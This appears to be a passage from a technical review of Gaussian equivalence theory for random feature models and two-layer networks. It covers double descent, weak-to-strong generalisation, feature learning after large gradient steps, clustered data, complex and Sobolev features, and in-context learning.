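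Aguirre-López and colleagues simulated networks with input dimension d = 30 and p = 10,000 neurons, trained with the squared loss to predict the sign of a random polynomial with linear and quadratic parts of equal size. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell in two steps, first when n reached the order of d and again when it reached the order of d²/2 = 450. The error then rose to a peak near n = p. The theoretical curve closely matched the average over 50 simulations.

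With a purely linear target, the error peaked near n = 450 instead of dropping a second time, because the network fits spurious quadratic terms before it has enough data to set them to zero. More data can therefore increase the error. With enough neurons, 400 examples gave a higher error than 200.

These experiments measure classification error, and the labels depend on a linear function of the input, so neither of the two conditions for ordinary Gaussian equivalence holds. The Gaussian theory probably still works because the label changes sign when all parts of the target do. This symmetry makes the label uncorrelated with the square of the linear part, so ridge regression should not produce a chi-squared term.

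*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) assumes the equivalence for squared errors and uses it to compare one large random feature model with an average of several smaller ones that have the same total number of neurons. Under this Gaussian assumption, the large model always has the lowest squared test error if the ridge penalty is optimal. According to the paper, Defilippis and colleagues rigorously justified the assumption for a single model by bounding the relative error.

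### A student that learns from a weaker teacher

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* depends on Gaussian universality in a more demanding way. Oliveira and Paquette study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels outperforms it. The weak teacher is a random feature model with d^α neurons. It trains on unlimited data, so its only source of error is its limited width. The student is an infinitely wide random feature model that starts from zero and learns the teacher's predictions by continuous-time gradient descent. The inputs and initial weights are uniform on the sphere.

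The student can improve on the teacher because it learns low-degree functions faster than high-degree ones. If the target has degree k, training can stop after the student has learned the degree-k part of the teacher's predictions but before it copies most of the teacher's mistakes, many of which have a higher degree. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher exactly.

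For ReLU and a target that is a single spherical harmonic of degree k, a teacher with d^α neurons has squared error of order d^(−(α−k)) when α > k. If the student's training is stopped at a suitable time, its error is of the order of the square of the teacher's error. For example, on a quadratic target (k = 2), a teacher with d³ neurons has error of order 1/d, and the student reaches order 1/d². A teacher with only d² neurons fails to learn a constant fraction of the same target, and the student reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

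Oliveira and Paquette's formulas also imply that, for a target of variance 1, no student's error can be smaller than the square of the teacher's error. For some mixed targets, no student can achieve even this improvement. They consider a quadratic target with a small degree-four part whose variance is of order d^(−5). With d⁵ neurons, the teacher's error is of order d^(−3), while the best student's error is of order d^(−5), which is only the teacher's error to the power 5/3. By the time the student has learned the degree-four part, it has also copied degree-four errors that the teacher made on the quadratic part.

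The study uses squared error to train and evaluate both the teacher and the student. This puts it on the safe side of the boundary that Wen and colleagues found, so a target concentrated along one direction is not a reason to expect failure. Gaussian equivalence normally means that the *difference* between the true and predicted errors goes to zero. That is not enough here, because if the errors themselves go to zero, it allows a true error of 2/d with a prediction of 1/d, or even a true student error of 1/d with a prediction of 1/d². Oliveira and Paquette therefore assume that the *ratio* of the true error to the predicted one approaches 1 for both the teacher and the student.

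Existing theorems make this assumption plausible for the teacher. The formula is the unlimited-data limit of one that Defilippis and colleagues proved for ridge regression, where they also bounded the relative error under conditions on the features. The assumption is harder to justify for the student, because the student's error depends on the teacher's random features through both the teacher's predictions and the mistakes that remain in them.

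*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for a related pipeline in which both models use ridge regression on finite training sets. The proof requires quadratic expressions in the features to stay close to their averages. The bound limits the difference between the true and predicted student errors, so it controls their ratio only when it is much smaller than the student's error.

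Simulations support the stronger assumption at small sizes. For a quadratic target and a teacher with d³ neurons, Oliveira and Paquette found that the formula closely matched the student's error at d = 8, 16 and 28. The largest teacher has about 22,000 neurons.

A 2025 theorem by Medvedev and colleagues gives partial confirmation without any Gaussian assumption. For a fixed input dimension and a very wide teacher, it guarantees that the student's error is at most about the teacher's error to the power 1.49. The true student error therefore falls faster than the teacher's in that limit, but the exponent of 2 still depends on the Gaussian assumption.

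## Failure when training moves the hidden weights

A random feature model needs about d² neurons to learn a quadratic target because its hidden weights never adapt to the data. If training also changes the hidden weights, a network with far fewer neurons can learn some nonlinear targets. The near-linearity of the feature function explains how this begins, because it determines how the first gradient step changes the hidden weights. A large first step moves them to where the feature function is noticeably curved.

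### The first gradient step adds a rank-one term

With the squared loss, the downhill direction for the weights of neuron j is

θ_j · (1/n) Σ_i r_i σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i.

If we hold the residuals r_i fixed, the part after θ_j is the gradient with respect to w of the training-set average (1/n) Σ_i r_i σ(w·x_i), taken at w = w_j. With unlimited data, this average becomes the feature function of the residual, and the downhill direction is

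θ_j ∇φ_r(w_j).

If φ_r(w) = c + b·w, all the neurons move along b, so the update has rank one. An untrained network with small output weights predicts almost zero, so its initial residual r(x) is nearly the label, and b = μ_1 E[r(x)x] points along the linear part of the target.

For the earlier ReLU example, g(x) = x_1 + He_2(x_1), the slope of the feature function is 0.5 + 0.564w_1. At d = 100, the slope typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.056, so it is nearly the same for all neurons.

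A finite training set makes the gradients differ more from neuron to neuron. σ′(G) has mean μ_1, so σ′ is the sum of μ_1 and a mean-zero part. The μ_1 part contributes the same vector to every neuron's gradient, while the mean-zero part contributes a vector that varies between neurons. When n is proportional to d, the two contributions have comparable length. For ReLU with n = 3d and labels of variance 1, half of which comes from a linear component, the neuron-specific part supplies about 29 per cent of each gradient's squared length.

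These neuron-specific parts point in nearly unrelated directions, so they do not add up across the network. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues prove in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that, after subtracting the rank-one term, the largest singular value of the remainder is smaller than that of the whole gradient matrix by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms. The update is therefore close to rank one as a matrix, although the individual gradients are not close to a common vector. The proof requires a smooth activation with μ_1 ≠ 0, and it extends to other smooth losses such as the logistic loss.

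### Small steps preserve the equivalence

The initial output weights are θ_j = a_j/√p, with a_j drawn from N(0, 1/p). Ba and colleagues scale the learning rate η so that the shared part of the gradient moves neuron j by η a_j b. With η of order 1, each neuron moves by about 1/√p. For example, if p = d = 10,000, η = 1 and b has length 0.5, a typical neuron moves by 0.005. The overlap between two neurons typically changes by less than 0.0001, compared with a typical overlap of 0.01.

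These movements add up because they all lie along the same line. The largest singular value of the update is about η‖b‖, which is comparable to that of the initial weight matrix. Once η passes a threshold, the leading singular vector of the new weight matrix aligns with the linear part of the target. For tanh neurons, p = d, n = 4d and a noiseless target of variance 1, with half the variance from its linear part, the formula from Ba and colleagues gives a threshold of η ≈ 1.9. At η = 4, the squared overlap between the singular vector and the target direction is about 0.52.

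Suppose the output weights are fitted by ridge regression on fresh data after the hidden weights have been trained for any fixed number of small steps. The test error then still approaches that of the surrogate μ_1 w_j·x + μ_* z_j, now with the updated weights. The theorem assumes an odd, smooth activation and a target that depends on one direction and has a linear part. Its proof relies on the neurons staying nearly perpendicular. The equivalence implies that the network still cannot beat the best linear function of the input, however many neurons and examples it has at linear scaling.

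One small step still lowers the limiting test error relative to the initial random features for every n/d and p/d, but the gain disappears as p/d grows. The updated features respond more strongly to the target direction, so the ridge penalty shrinks the useful part of the fit less.

The theorem does not cover cases where the number of steps grows with the dimension, and Ba and colleagues found that longer training breaks the equivalence in practice. In one simulation, both the neurons and the target used ReLU, with d = 512, p = 1,024 and η = 0.1. The Gaussian prediction matched the test loss early in training but later overestimated it. Correlations between the network's prediction and each part of the target showed that the network learned the linear part first and began to learn the nonlinear part after about 30 steps, when the overestimate appeared. The overestimate occurs because the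 Gaussian model cannot represent this second phase.

### Large steps make the feature function curved

With η of order √p, each neuron moves a distance comparable to its own length. Let v be the unit vector along b, and let s = v·x. The weighted sum of neuron j after the step is approximately

w_j·x + h_j s, with h_j = η a_j ‖b‖.

The shift strength h_j is a Gaussian variable of order 1. In the example with p = d = 10,000, setting η = 100 changes the overlap between two neurons by about 0.25, so they are no longer nearly perpendicular.

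The feature function is now nonlinear over the neurons, however large d is. In the ReLU example, if the step gives w_1 a standard deviation of 0.5 across neurons, a linear function of w explains about 94 per cent of the variance of φ_g at any d. With random initial weights, it explained 99.994 per cent at d = 10,000.

To see how the network can use the new weights, take a group of neurons whose h_j are all close to some value h. When we average their outputs, the random parts w_j·x cancel and leave

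E_G[σ(G + hs)].

This is a smoothed version of the activation, applied to the learned direction. For the error function erf, it equals erf(hs/√3). If the target is erf(u·x) and v is close to u, neurons with h = √3 reproduce the target.

For a general target, let τ* be the smallest mean squared difference between the target and a smoothed activation, over all h. Ba and colleagues prove that for a bounded activation, a suitable ridge penalty and a large enough ratio n/d, the test error is at most

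10τ* + C(√(τ* d/n) + d/n),

where C is a constant. When the neurons and the target both use the error function, τ* = 0 and the error falls at least as fast as d/n. The nonlinear part of this target has variance 0.040, which small steps cannot remove at linear scaling. They also prove that a large step beats the best linear function when the neurons and the target both use tanh. For softplus, log(1 + e^z), τ* is about 0.03, and the simulated test error did not approach zero even after a large step. One step can therefore learn a nonlinear function well only if the activation suits the target.

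The case η = p^α, with α between 0 and 1/2, lies between these extremes. In the expansion of σ(w_j·x + h_j s) in powers of s, the coefficient of s^k in each neuron is of order p^(k(α − 1/2)). Across p neurons, these coefficients form a vector with length of order p^(k(α − 1/2) + 1/2). The s^k term stands out from the random part of the features when this length grows with p, which requires α > (k − 1)/(2k). *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* reports that earlier work by Moniri and others found that the training and test errors change at exactly these exponents.

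| Step size p^α | Highest degree the network can learn along the learned direction |
|---|---|
| 0 < α < 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/4 < α < 1/3 | 2 |
| 1/3 < α < 3/8 | 3 |
| α = 1/2 | no fixed limit |

Gaussian equivalence thus breaks down one degree at a time as the step gets larger.

### Nonlinear along one direction, linear in the others

The large step changes how the neurons respond to s, but their weights in the other d − 1 directions remain close to random. This suggests keeping s exact and applying Gaussian equivalence to the rest of the input. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) proves that this works for ridge regression at linear scaling. For each value of s, the equivalent model replaces the features with a linear function of the other input directions plus Gaussian noise, chosen to match the mean and covariance of the real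 features given s.

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, give the equivalent feature map explicitly when all the neurons receive the same shift hs:

σ(w_j·x + hs) → m_0(s) + m_1(s) w_j·x + m_2(s) z_j.

The z_j are independent standard Gaussian variables. The coefficients are

- m_0(s) = E[σ(G + hs)],
- m_1(s) = E[Gσ(G + hs)]/c,
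- m_2(s)² = E[σ(G + hs)²] − c m_1(s)² − m_0(s)²,

where G now has variance c. This variance is somewhat larger than 1 because a large step also amplifies the neuron-specific parts of the gradient, which Cui and colleagues treat as extra random weights.

When h = 0 and c = 1, the coefficients are the usual μ_0, μ_1 and μ_*. Otherwise they depend on the input through s. For the error function with c = 1, m_0 is 0 and m_1 is 0.65 at hs = 0. At hs = 2, m_0 rises to 0.90 and m_1 falls to 0.17, because the neurons are close to saturation and respond weakly to the other directions.

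If the initial output weights are random, the shift strength varies between neurons, and the network can combine many different functions of s. But it can learn at most functions of the form

A(s) + B(s)·x,

where A(s) is a number and B(s) is a vector. (At quadratic scaling, the conditional model needs only s and He_2(s) in exact form.)

Dandi and colleagues illustrate the limits with two targets. For x_1 + x_1x_2, the linear part is x_1, so the network learns that direction in the first step. The product x_1x_2 is linear in x_2 once x_1 is fixed, so the network can learn it when p is proportional to d. For x_1 + x_2x_3, the network learns the same direction in the first step but cannot learn x_2x_3. In simulations with d = 256, one large step gave a much lower test error than random features on the first target but not on the second.

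Cui and colleagues derive the test error for single-direction targets with the non-rigorous replica method. They replace the trained network with a simplified model whose weights are independent random weights plus a rank-one term. This model ignores some structure in the neuron-specific gradients, but the resulting error curves closely match simulations of trained networks. In one simulation with tanh neurons, a tanh target and d = p = 2,000, the average prediction as a function of u·x was a straight line without the gradient step and accurately followed the target's curve after a step computed on 2.5d examples.

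With n proportional to d, one gradient step can learn only the direction of the target's linear part. If the target's lowest-degree part has degree ℓ, the gradient of its feature function has squared length of order d^(−(ℓ−1)), while sampling noise contributes about d/n. The signal matches the noise when n is of order d^ℓ. Dandi and colleagues prove that a single step needs about d^ℓ examples and that, when ℓ is at least two, a step with enough examples can learn several directions at once.

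### The changed function space

Another way to describe the effect of a large step is to ask which functions the new features favour. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, do this for a target that depends on one direction u and has a linear part. Given the training data, w_j + η a_j b is exactly Gaussian over the random initialisation, because w_j and a_j are independent Gaussian variables. The covariance is no longer the same in every direction, and for steps between order 1 and √p it is approximately

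(I + B uuᵀ)/d.

B measures the extra variance along the target direction, and for p proportional to d it grows like η².

With these weights, the kernel is the original one applied to inputs whose component along u is multiplied by √(1 + B). Training the hidden layer is therefore equivalent to either changing the distribution of the weights or stretching the inputs along u.

Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn a function with a larger eigenvalue under the kernel. For an eigenfunction of mean zero and variance 1, the eigenvalue is the mean square of its feature function over the neurons. With ReLU, the feature function of u·x is w·u/2, so the eigenvalue of u·x rises from 1/(4d) to (1 + B)/(4d), a factor of 26 at B = 25. The eigenvalue of v·x does not change for any v perpendicular to u.

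Before the step, the eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue is proportional to ‖x‖, which is nearly constant in high dimension. Lobo and colleagues prove that the step mixes this function with a quadratic function of u·x. This happens because the average output of the new ReLU neurons is proportional to √(‖x‖² + B(u·x)²), which increases with |u·x|. The quadratic part has a coefficient of order B/d, which is small unless the step is close to order √p.

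An experiment with d = 300 compared kernel regression with a trained ReLU network of width 400 on the target 2t² + 3t + 4 sin(2t), where t = u·x. As the number of training examples grew, the network's test error approached that of the new kernel. The kernel had an advantage because the researchers gave it the true direction u, which the network had to learn.

### A second step depends on the curvature

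Once neurons overlap with a learned direction, parts of the feature function that were negligible at initialisation affect the next gradient. For the target x_1 + x_1x_2 and ReLU neurons of length 1,

φ_y(w) = 0.5w_1 + 0.399w_1w_2.

The slope in the second coordinate is 0.399w_1. For a random neuron at d = 10,000, this is about 0.004, but for a neuron with w_1 = 0.5 it is 0.2. The first step makes w_1 positive in some neurons and negative in others, so the second step pushes them in different directions along x_2, and the update no longer has rank one.

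Dandi and colleagues turn this into a general rule for large steps that each use a fresh batch of order d examples. A step can learn a new direction if the target has a linear part in that direction when the already learned coordinates are held fixed. For example, if the target is x_1 + x_2 + x_1² − x_2², the first step learns the direction x_1 + x_2. The quadratic part equals (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2), which is linear in x_1 − x_2 when x_1 + x_2 is held fixed, so the next step learns x_1 − x_2. If the target is instead x_1 + x_2 + x_1² + x_2², it depends on x_1 − x_2 only through (x_1 − x_2)², and no fixed number of such steps learns that direction.

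They proved the rule for polynomial activations and a fixed number of neurons. With p proportional to d, the conditional equivalence saves a step, because the output weights can fit a linear function of the directions that the hidden layer has not yet learned. Their comparison includes these targets:

| Target | Neurons and examples for random features | Steps with p fixed | Steps with p proportional to d |
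|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_1x_2 | about d² | 2 | 1 |
| x_1 + x_1x_2 + He_3(x_2)x_3 | about d⁴ | 3 | 2 |
| x_1 + x_2x_3 | about d² | no fixed number suffices | no fixed number suffices |

Moniri and Hassani, in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analyse the second step in more detail for p proportional to d and step sizes η_1 = p^(α_1) and η_2 = p^(α_2), with both exponents below 1/2. They expand the second gradient in powers of b·x, the direction that the first step learned. The k-th term adds the vector

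(1/n) Σ_i y_i (b·x_i)^k x_i

to the weights, multiplied by a different number for each neuron. Each extra power of b·x brings another factor of η_1 a_j, which is of order p^(α_1 − 1/2), so the k-th term has size p^(α_2 + k(α_1 − 1/2)). It therefore remains visible only if k ≤ α_2/(1/2 − α_1). With α_1 = α_2 = 0.2, no new terms are visible, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one step of size η_1 + η_2. With α_1 = 0.3 and α_2 = 0.4, up to two new terms are visible.

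Reusing the first step's examples in the second step can also change which directions the weights learn. For example, the target He_3(u·x) has no linear part. If the first step used example i, then b·x_i contains a contribution of about μ_1(d/n)y_i, because b contains a multiple of x_i. The k = 2 term then contains the average of y_i³x_i, and y³ has a linear part in u·x even though y has none. Fresh examples lack this contribution. Moniri and Hassani prove that with fresh data, for targets that are sums of functions of single directions, the second step never aligns the weights with a direction that has no linear part.

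Moniri and Hassani confirmed this difference in a simulation with tanh neurons, d = 14,000, p = 20,000 and n = 40,000. When both steps used the same data, the weight matrix had two singular values outside the bulk, and the second singular vector aligned with u. With fresh data, there was no alignment. The limits that Dandi and colleagues found therefore depend partly on using each example only once. Moniri and Hassani's theorems describe the weights and do not give the test error.

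### Trained weights can be Gaussian without a linear feature function

In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam measured how far trained weights depart from their initial Gaussian distribution. They trained a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each on MNIST 1,000 times, starting from different random weights and running for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) each time. They analysed the three 10 × 10 weight matrices after the first hidden layer. The average test accuracy was about 89 per cent.

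They first compared the trained matrices with the simplest Gaussian model, in which all entries are independent and have the same variance. From each matrix they calculated 13 sums of its entries or of products of two entries. None of these sums changes when the rows and columns are renumbered in the same way. Before training, the averages over the 1,000 runs were about one standard error from their expected values. After training, they were 64 standard errors away on average, and the gap was largest in the last layer. With uniform instead of Gaussian initial weights, the average gap was 234 standard errors.

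A more general Gaussian model with 13 parameters, which allows correlations between entries, fitted much better. Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted it to the same 13 averages and used it to predict 39 averages of products of three or four entries. After training, the predictions were off by much less than one standard deviation.

This second test is much more lenient than the first because it measures error in standard deviations across runs instead of standard errors of the mean. With 1,000 runs, one standard deviation is about 32 standard errors, so an error of 0.1 standard deviations is about three standard errors. The fit supports approximate Gaussianity but does not rule out detectable departures from it. The researchers found specific departures when they trained networks with up to 640 neurons per layer.

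None of these measurements tests whether the feature functions φ_g are linear, because they concern only the distribution of the weights. They also leave out the first weight matrix, whose rows are the input weights w_j. Even a perfect Gaussian fit to that matrix would not show that the feature functions are linear. After the large step that Lobo and colleagues study, the weights are exactly Gaussian given the training data, but the feature function can curve along the learned direction.

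## Structured inputs, real data and other kinds of features

Most of the results so far assume Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. Images and text are not Gaussian, their variance differs greatly between directions, and they often form clusters. Unequal variance is easier to handle than clustering because a Gaussian model can have any covariance matrix. When the data are clustered, training can align the network with the directions in which they are least Gaussian.

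### Images made by neural networks

In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt and colleagues tested their conjecture about deep generators on artificial images. As in the hidden manifold model, a teacher network computes the label from D hidden variables, and a student network learns from the data, which here are images with N pixel values. The teacher's weights are random.

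The researchers estimated the conjecture's two covariance matrices by sampling from the generator. They inserted the estimates into differential equations for online training and compared the solution with a single training run. The teacher and the student each had two hidden neurons.

| Generator | D | N | Agreement with the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, random weights | 800 | 8,000 | Very good |
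| Five convolutional layers, random weights | 100 | 3,072 | Very good |
| Convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 | 100 | 3,072 | Good for the test error and output weights |
| Real NVP, an invertible network trained on CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 3,072 | Very good |

With the trained convolutional generator, the covariances of the student's weighted sums fluctuated more after about 300,000 steps. Goldt and colleagues attribute this to the small number of hidden variables, D, since the theory assumes that D is large. The better match with Real NVP supports their explanation, although the two generators also differ in other ways.

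In another experiment, closer to the random feature model, the researchers passed greyscale images from a generator trained on CIFAR100 through random neurons with a sign activation, then fitted the output weights by logistic regression. The predicted test error matched the simulations for several numbers of neurons.

Goldt and colleagues also built a generator whose images vary mostly along one direction. It has two layers of 5,000 neurons, and the second weight matrix is the inverse of the first. The largest eigenvalue of its pixel covariance was about ten times that of the trained convolutional generator. During much of training, the student's hidden weight vectors grew exponentially while its output weights shrank to zero. They do not explain this behaviour.

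These experiments test whether Gaussian formulas give the right errors, not whether φ_g is linear in w. The labels are also artificial, because they come from a random teacher that isn't designed to distinguish cars from planes, whereas the labels in a real classification task depend on what the image shows.

### What clusters change

Suppose the inputs form two equally large clusters, x = ym + z, where the label y is +1 or −1, m is a fixed vector of length 2, and z is standard Gaussian. At d = 100, the cluster centres are typically about 0.4 apart along a random direction. The weighted sum w·x of a random neuron is therefore almost exactly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about −0.003. Along m, the centres are 4 apart, so the histogram of the projected inputs has two humps and an excess kurtosis of −1.28.

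Training favours the direction m because m separates the classes. In a random feature model, the linear part of the prediction has the weight vector μ_1 Σ_j θ_j w_j, which can point along m even if every output weight is small. A classifier that predicts the sign of m·x is wrong on 2.3 per cent of inputs. If we replace y and x by jointly Gaussian variables with the same covariances and use the sign of the variable replacing y as the label, the same classifier is wrong on 14.8 per cent.

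The feature function stays nearly linear, however. For the error function as activation and w of length 1,

φ_y(w) = erf(w·m/√3).

At d = 100, a linear function of w explains more than 99.9 per cent of the variance of φ_y. In general, averaging g(x) over the two clusters is the same as averaging g(x) exp(−‖m‖²/2) cosh(m·x) over a standard Gaussian. The clusters therefore only change g, and the earlier Hermite calculation still applies if the distance between them stays fixed as d grows. If ‖m‖ = √d instead, a linear function explains about 97 per cent of the variance for every d.

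Clustered data can therefore satisfy claim (a) and still violate claim (c).

### When a single Gaussian is enough

In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) use the non-rigorous replica method to calculate the errors of linear models trained on Gaussian clusters. The label depends on the input x through u·x for one direction u. They find that the cluster means don't affect the errors if u is uncorrelated with them in a suitable sense, the models are trained with a ridge penalty, and the loss and the label rule are unchanged when all signs flip. If the clusters also share a covariance, replacing them with a single Gaussian gives the same training and test errors. A uniformly random u meets the condition on the means.

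For a target that correlates with the clusters, they solve ridge regression with two clusters at ±m and identity covariance. The test error equals the error for a single Gaussian multiplied by

1 − A(u·m)²,

where A depends on the number of examples, the penalty, the noise and the lengths of u and m. In simulations they used d = 500, n = 1.2d and a penalty of 0.7. For these values and a noiseless target with u = m of length 1, the formula gives an error 11 per cent below that of the single Gaussian. The correction disappears as the penalty goes to zero, provided that there are more examples than dimensions.

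But the single Gaussian in this formula has the covariance of one cluster, which omits the spread between the cluster centres. A Gaussian with the covariance of the whole data set reproduces the factor 1 − A(u·m)² exactly, again because squared losses depend only on means and covariances. The ridge example therefore does not contradict claim (c), which requires the full covariance to match. Pesce and colleagues also found departures from the single-Gaussian prediction with logistic regression, where the shape of the distribution can matter too.

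The experiments passed real images from MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) through random neurons and replaced the real labels with those of a random linear target. With almost no penalty, both errors matched the formula for Gaussian inputs with identity covariance. With larger penalties, the errors matched those for a Gaussian with the measured covariance in the two cases shown, ridge regression on CIFAR10 and logistic regression on MNIST.

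Ridge regression on the raw CIFAR10 images, without the random neurons, had the predicted training error but a clearly different test error. Pesce and colleagues suspect that this is because the clusters in the raw images have different covariances. The matching training error is weak evidence for Gaussian behaviour, because unpenalised least squares with a linear target has an expected training error of (1 − d/n) times the noise variance for any inputs that span all d dimensions.

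### One Gaussian per class

If the label depends on the cluster, it is natural to use a separate Gaussian for each cluster. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) proves that this gives the right training error if, within each cluster, the prediction is close to Gaussian for every allowed set of output weights. Under further conditions, it also gives the right test error. The labels can depend on the cluster in any way, and the loss need not be convex.

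They verify the assumption for random features of Gaussian clusters in linear scaling. The activation must be smooth with μ_0 = 0, and no output weight may be too large. Within cluster c, with mean m_c, neuron j receives w_j·m_c plus a centred Gaussian variable z. It therefore acts like a neuron with input z and the shifted activation σ(z + w_j·m_c). The existing central limit theorems allow a different activation for each neuron.

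Dandi and colleagues trained a generator to produce Fashion-MNIST images of a requested class. They passed the images through 1,176 random tanh neurons and classified them by whether the class number was odd or even. A mixture of ten Gaussians with the same class means and covariances closely reproduced the training and test errors of both ridge and logistic regression. The labels in this task depend on what the image shows, unlike those in the random-teacher experiments. The proof does not cover the trained generator, so the evidence here is numerical.

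The Gaussian mixture fails if the data within a class are non-Gaussian along a direction that the classifier needs. In *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, Mai and Liao (2024) build each input from independent factors. A few informative factors have the form ys + e, where s is a fixed signal and e is noise with variance 1, and the many others contain only noise. They prove that the Gaussian mixture gives the right errors if e is Gaussian in every informative factor. The noise-only factors can have almost any symmetric distribution, because the classifier spreads its weight over many of them and their sum is nearly Gaussian.

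Suppose one factor is informative, with s = 1, and the classifier uses only this factor. It misclassifies 15.9 per cent of inputs if e is Gaussian and 21.1 per cent if e is uniform on an interval with the same variance, although the class means and covariances are the same in both cases.

Mai and Liao prove a partial exception for the squared loss. A classifier trained on the real data and one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture have the same limiting error on any given test set. But the error on real test data can differ from the error on Gaussian test data, as in the example. Mai and Liao also show that the squared loss, which is optimal for Gaussian mixtures, is not optimal in general.

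A further problem arises when each input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random scale. In every direction w, even a random one, w·x is then Gaussian only for a fixed scale. El Karoui, and separately Adomaityte and others, showed that the errors in this case depend on the distribution of the scale. The feature function can still be nearly linear, because for w of length 1 it is an average of nearly linear functions, one for each scale.

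In all these cases, the correction keeps a few variables exact and replaces the rest with Gaussian ones, as conditional Gaussian equivalence does when labels depend on a few directions.

### Complex-valued features

Networks for radio signals and medical imaging sometimes use complex numbers. A complex activation can respond to a weighted sum h and to its conjugate h̄ separately, so an equivalent that is linear in h alone can miss part of the response. Kanazawa proposes the surrogate

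f(h) → μ + c_1 h + c_2 h̄ + Gaussian noise,

where f is the activation. The constants come from the best fit of this form to f(h). For example, the activation max(Re h, 0) depends only on the real part of h. If the real and imaginary parts of h are independent with equal variance, then c_1 = c_2 = 1/4. The popular Split-ReLU applies ReLU to the real and imaginary parts separately, which gives c_1 = 1/2 and c_2 = 0.

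In the complex case, claim (a) becomes that φ_g is linear in w and its conjugate or, equivalently, in the 2d real numbers that make up w. The noise needs an extra parameter because its real and imaginary parts can have different variances or be correlated. With max(Re h, 0), for example, the noise is purely real. The surrogate must therefore match the mean of the squared noise as well as its mean squared magnitude.

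Kanazawa proves that the covariance matrices of the real features and the surrogate have the same limiting eigenvalue distribution, in expectation and at linear scaling. The proof requires weighted sums whose real and imaginary parts are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The equivalence of training and test errors is a conjecture.

### Training on gradients

In some scientific problems, the data include the slope of the target as well as its value. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues fit both. The slope of the prediction along a direction v is

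Σ_j θ_j (w_j·v) σ′(w_j·x).

The slope is another random feature model, with activation σ′ and output weights θ_j(w_j·v). The theorem of Goldt and colleagues can therefore show that the slope and u·x are jointly Gaussian, as it does for the prediction and u·x. It does not show that the prediction and the slope are jointly Gaussian, because both depend on the same weighted sums w_j·x. Fisher and colleagues call this a "critical obstruction" to a proof, but suspect that a modified argument would work.

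Their surrogate replaces σ and σ′ with their linear parts plus noise, drawn independently for each. They tested it with d = 500, about 2,900 neurons with error-function activation, and about 1,200 training examples. After fitting the output weights, they compared the prediction, the slope and u·x with the surrogate on 2,000 new inputs. The individual and pairwise distributions agreed closely.

The noise terms are independent, even though they stand for functions of the same w_j·x, because the nonlinear remainders of σ and σ′ are uncorrelated. The error function is odd, so the remainder of σ is odd and that of σ′ is even, which makes their correlation zero. For SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that was also tested, the parities are reversed and the correlation is again zero.

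### Transformers that learn in context

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, alternates attention layers with small feedforward networks. Attention combines information from different parts of the input. In in-context learning, a trained transformer solves a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, Demir and Doğan (2025) study a model that puts a two-layer network on top of one simplified, linear attention layer.

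Each context contains ℓ examples of one task and a new input whose label the model must predict. Attention multiplies the new input by averages of y_i x_i and y_i² over the examples, which yields the d(d + 1) inputs of the two-layer network. One gradient step updates the hidden weights, and ridge regression on fresh data then fits the output weights. The contexts come from several sources with different distributions of inputs, tasks and noise.

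The context length grows like d. The numbers of training contexts and hidden neurons grow like d², in proportion to the two-layer network's roughly d² inputs. The equivalent model is nonlinear and replaces the activation with a polynomial of finite degree plus noise, because the gradient step and the data both create a few dominant directions. Along these directions, the weighted sums are large enough for higher powers to affect the prediction.

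The theorem assumes that, for each source, the covariance of the attention output is the identity plus a low-rank matrix. This is a strong assumption, since each output is a product of the new input and an average over the context. The theorem also requires that the gradient step and the dominant variances not be too large.

In simulations with d = 80, polynomials of degree four and five gave errors close to those of the transformer, even with step sizes at the limit the theorem allows. This agreement is partly expected for ReLU because, under Gaussian inputs, the components above degree four supply only 1.4 per cent of a ReLU neuron's variance, so replacing the neuron with a polynomial changes very little.

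In the simulations, larger gradient steps lowered the error when the tasks in one source varied mostly along one direction, but not when only the inputs did. Demir and Doğan then predicted star ratings from English and German product reviews, treating each language as a source. They reduced each review to 64 numbers and put 64 reviews in a context. The polynomial model again matched the transformer closely, and larger steps lowered the error.

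### Checking the assumption on a given network

For a particular network and data set, we can estimate the feature function directly.

1. Choose g, for example the learned predictor or its residual. Take m inputs that played no part in training and split them into halves A and B.
2. Draw R new weight vectors from the distribution of the initial weights, with R at least ten times d. The network's own neurons are unsuitable because g depends on them.
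3. For each new w, average g(x)σ(w·x) over each half. Call the results φ_A(w) and φ_B(w).
4. Regress each on w, with a constant term. The covariance of the two fitted functions over w, divided by the covariance of φ_A and φ_B, estimates the linear share of the variance.
5. Average φ_A and φ_B and compute the excess kurtosis over w.

The two halves are needed because a finite sample adds nonlinear noise. For ReLU at d = 100 and a g with linear and quadratic parts of equal size, the true linear share is 99.4 per cent, but a single regression on 1,000 inputs would give about 94 per cent. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average in the covariances.

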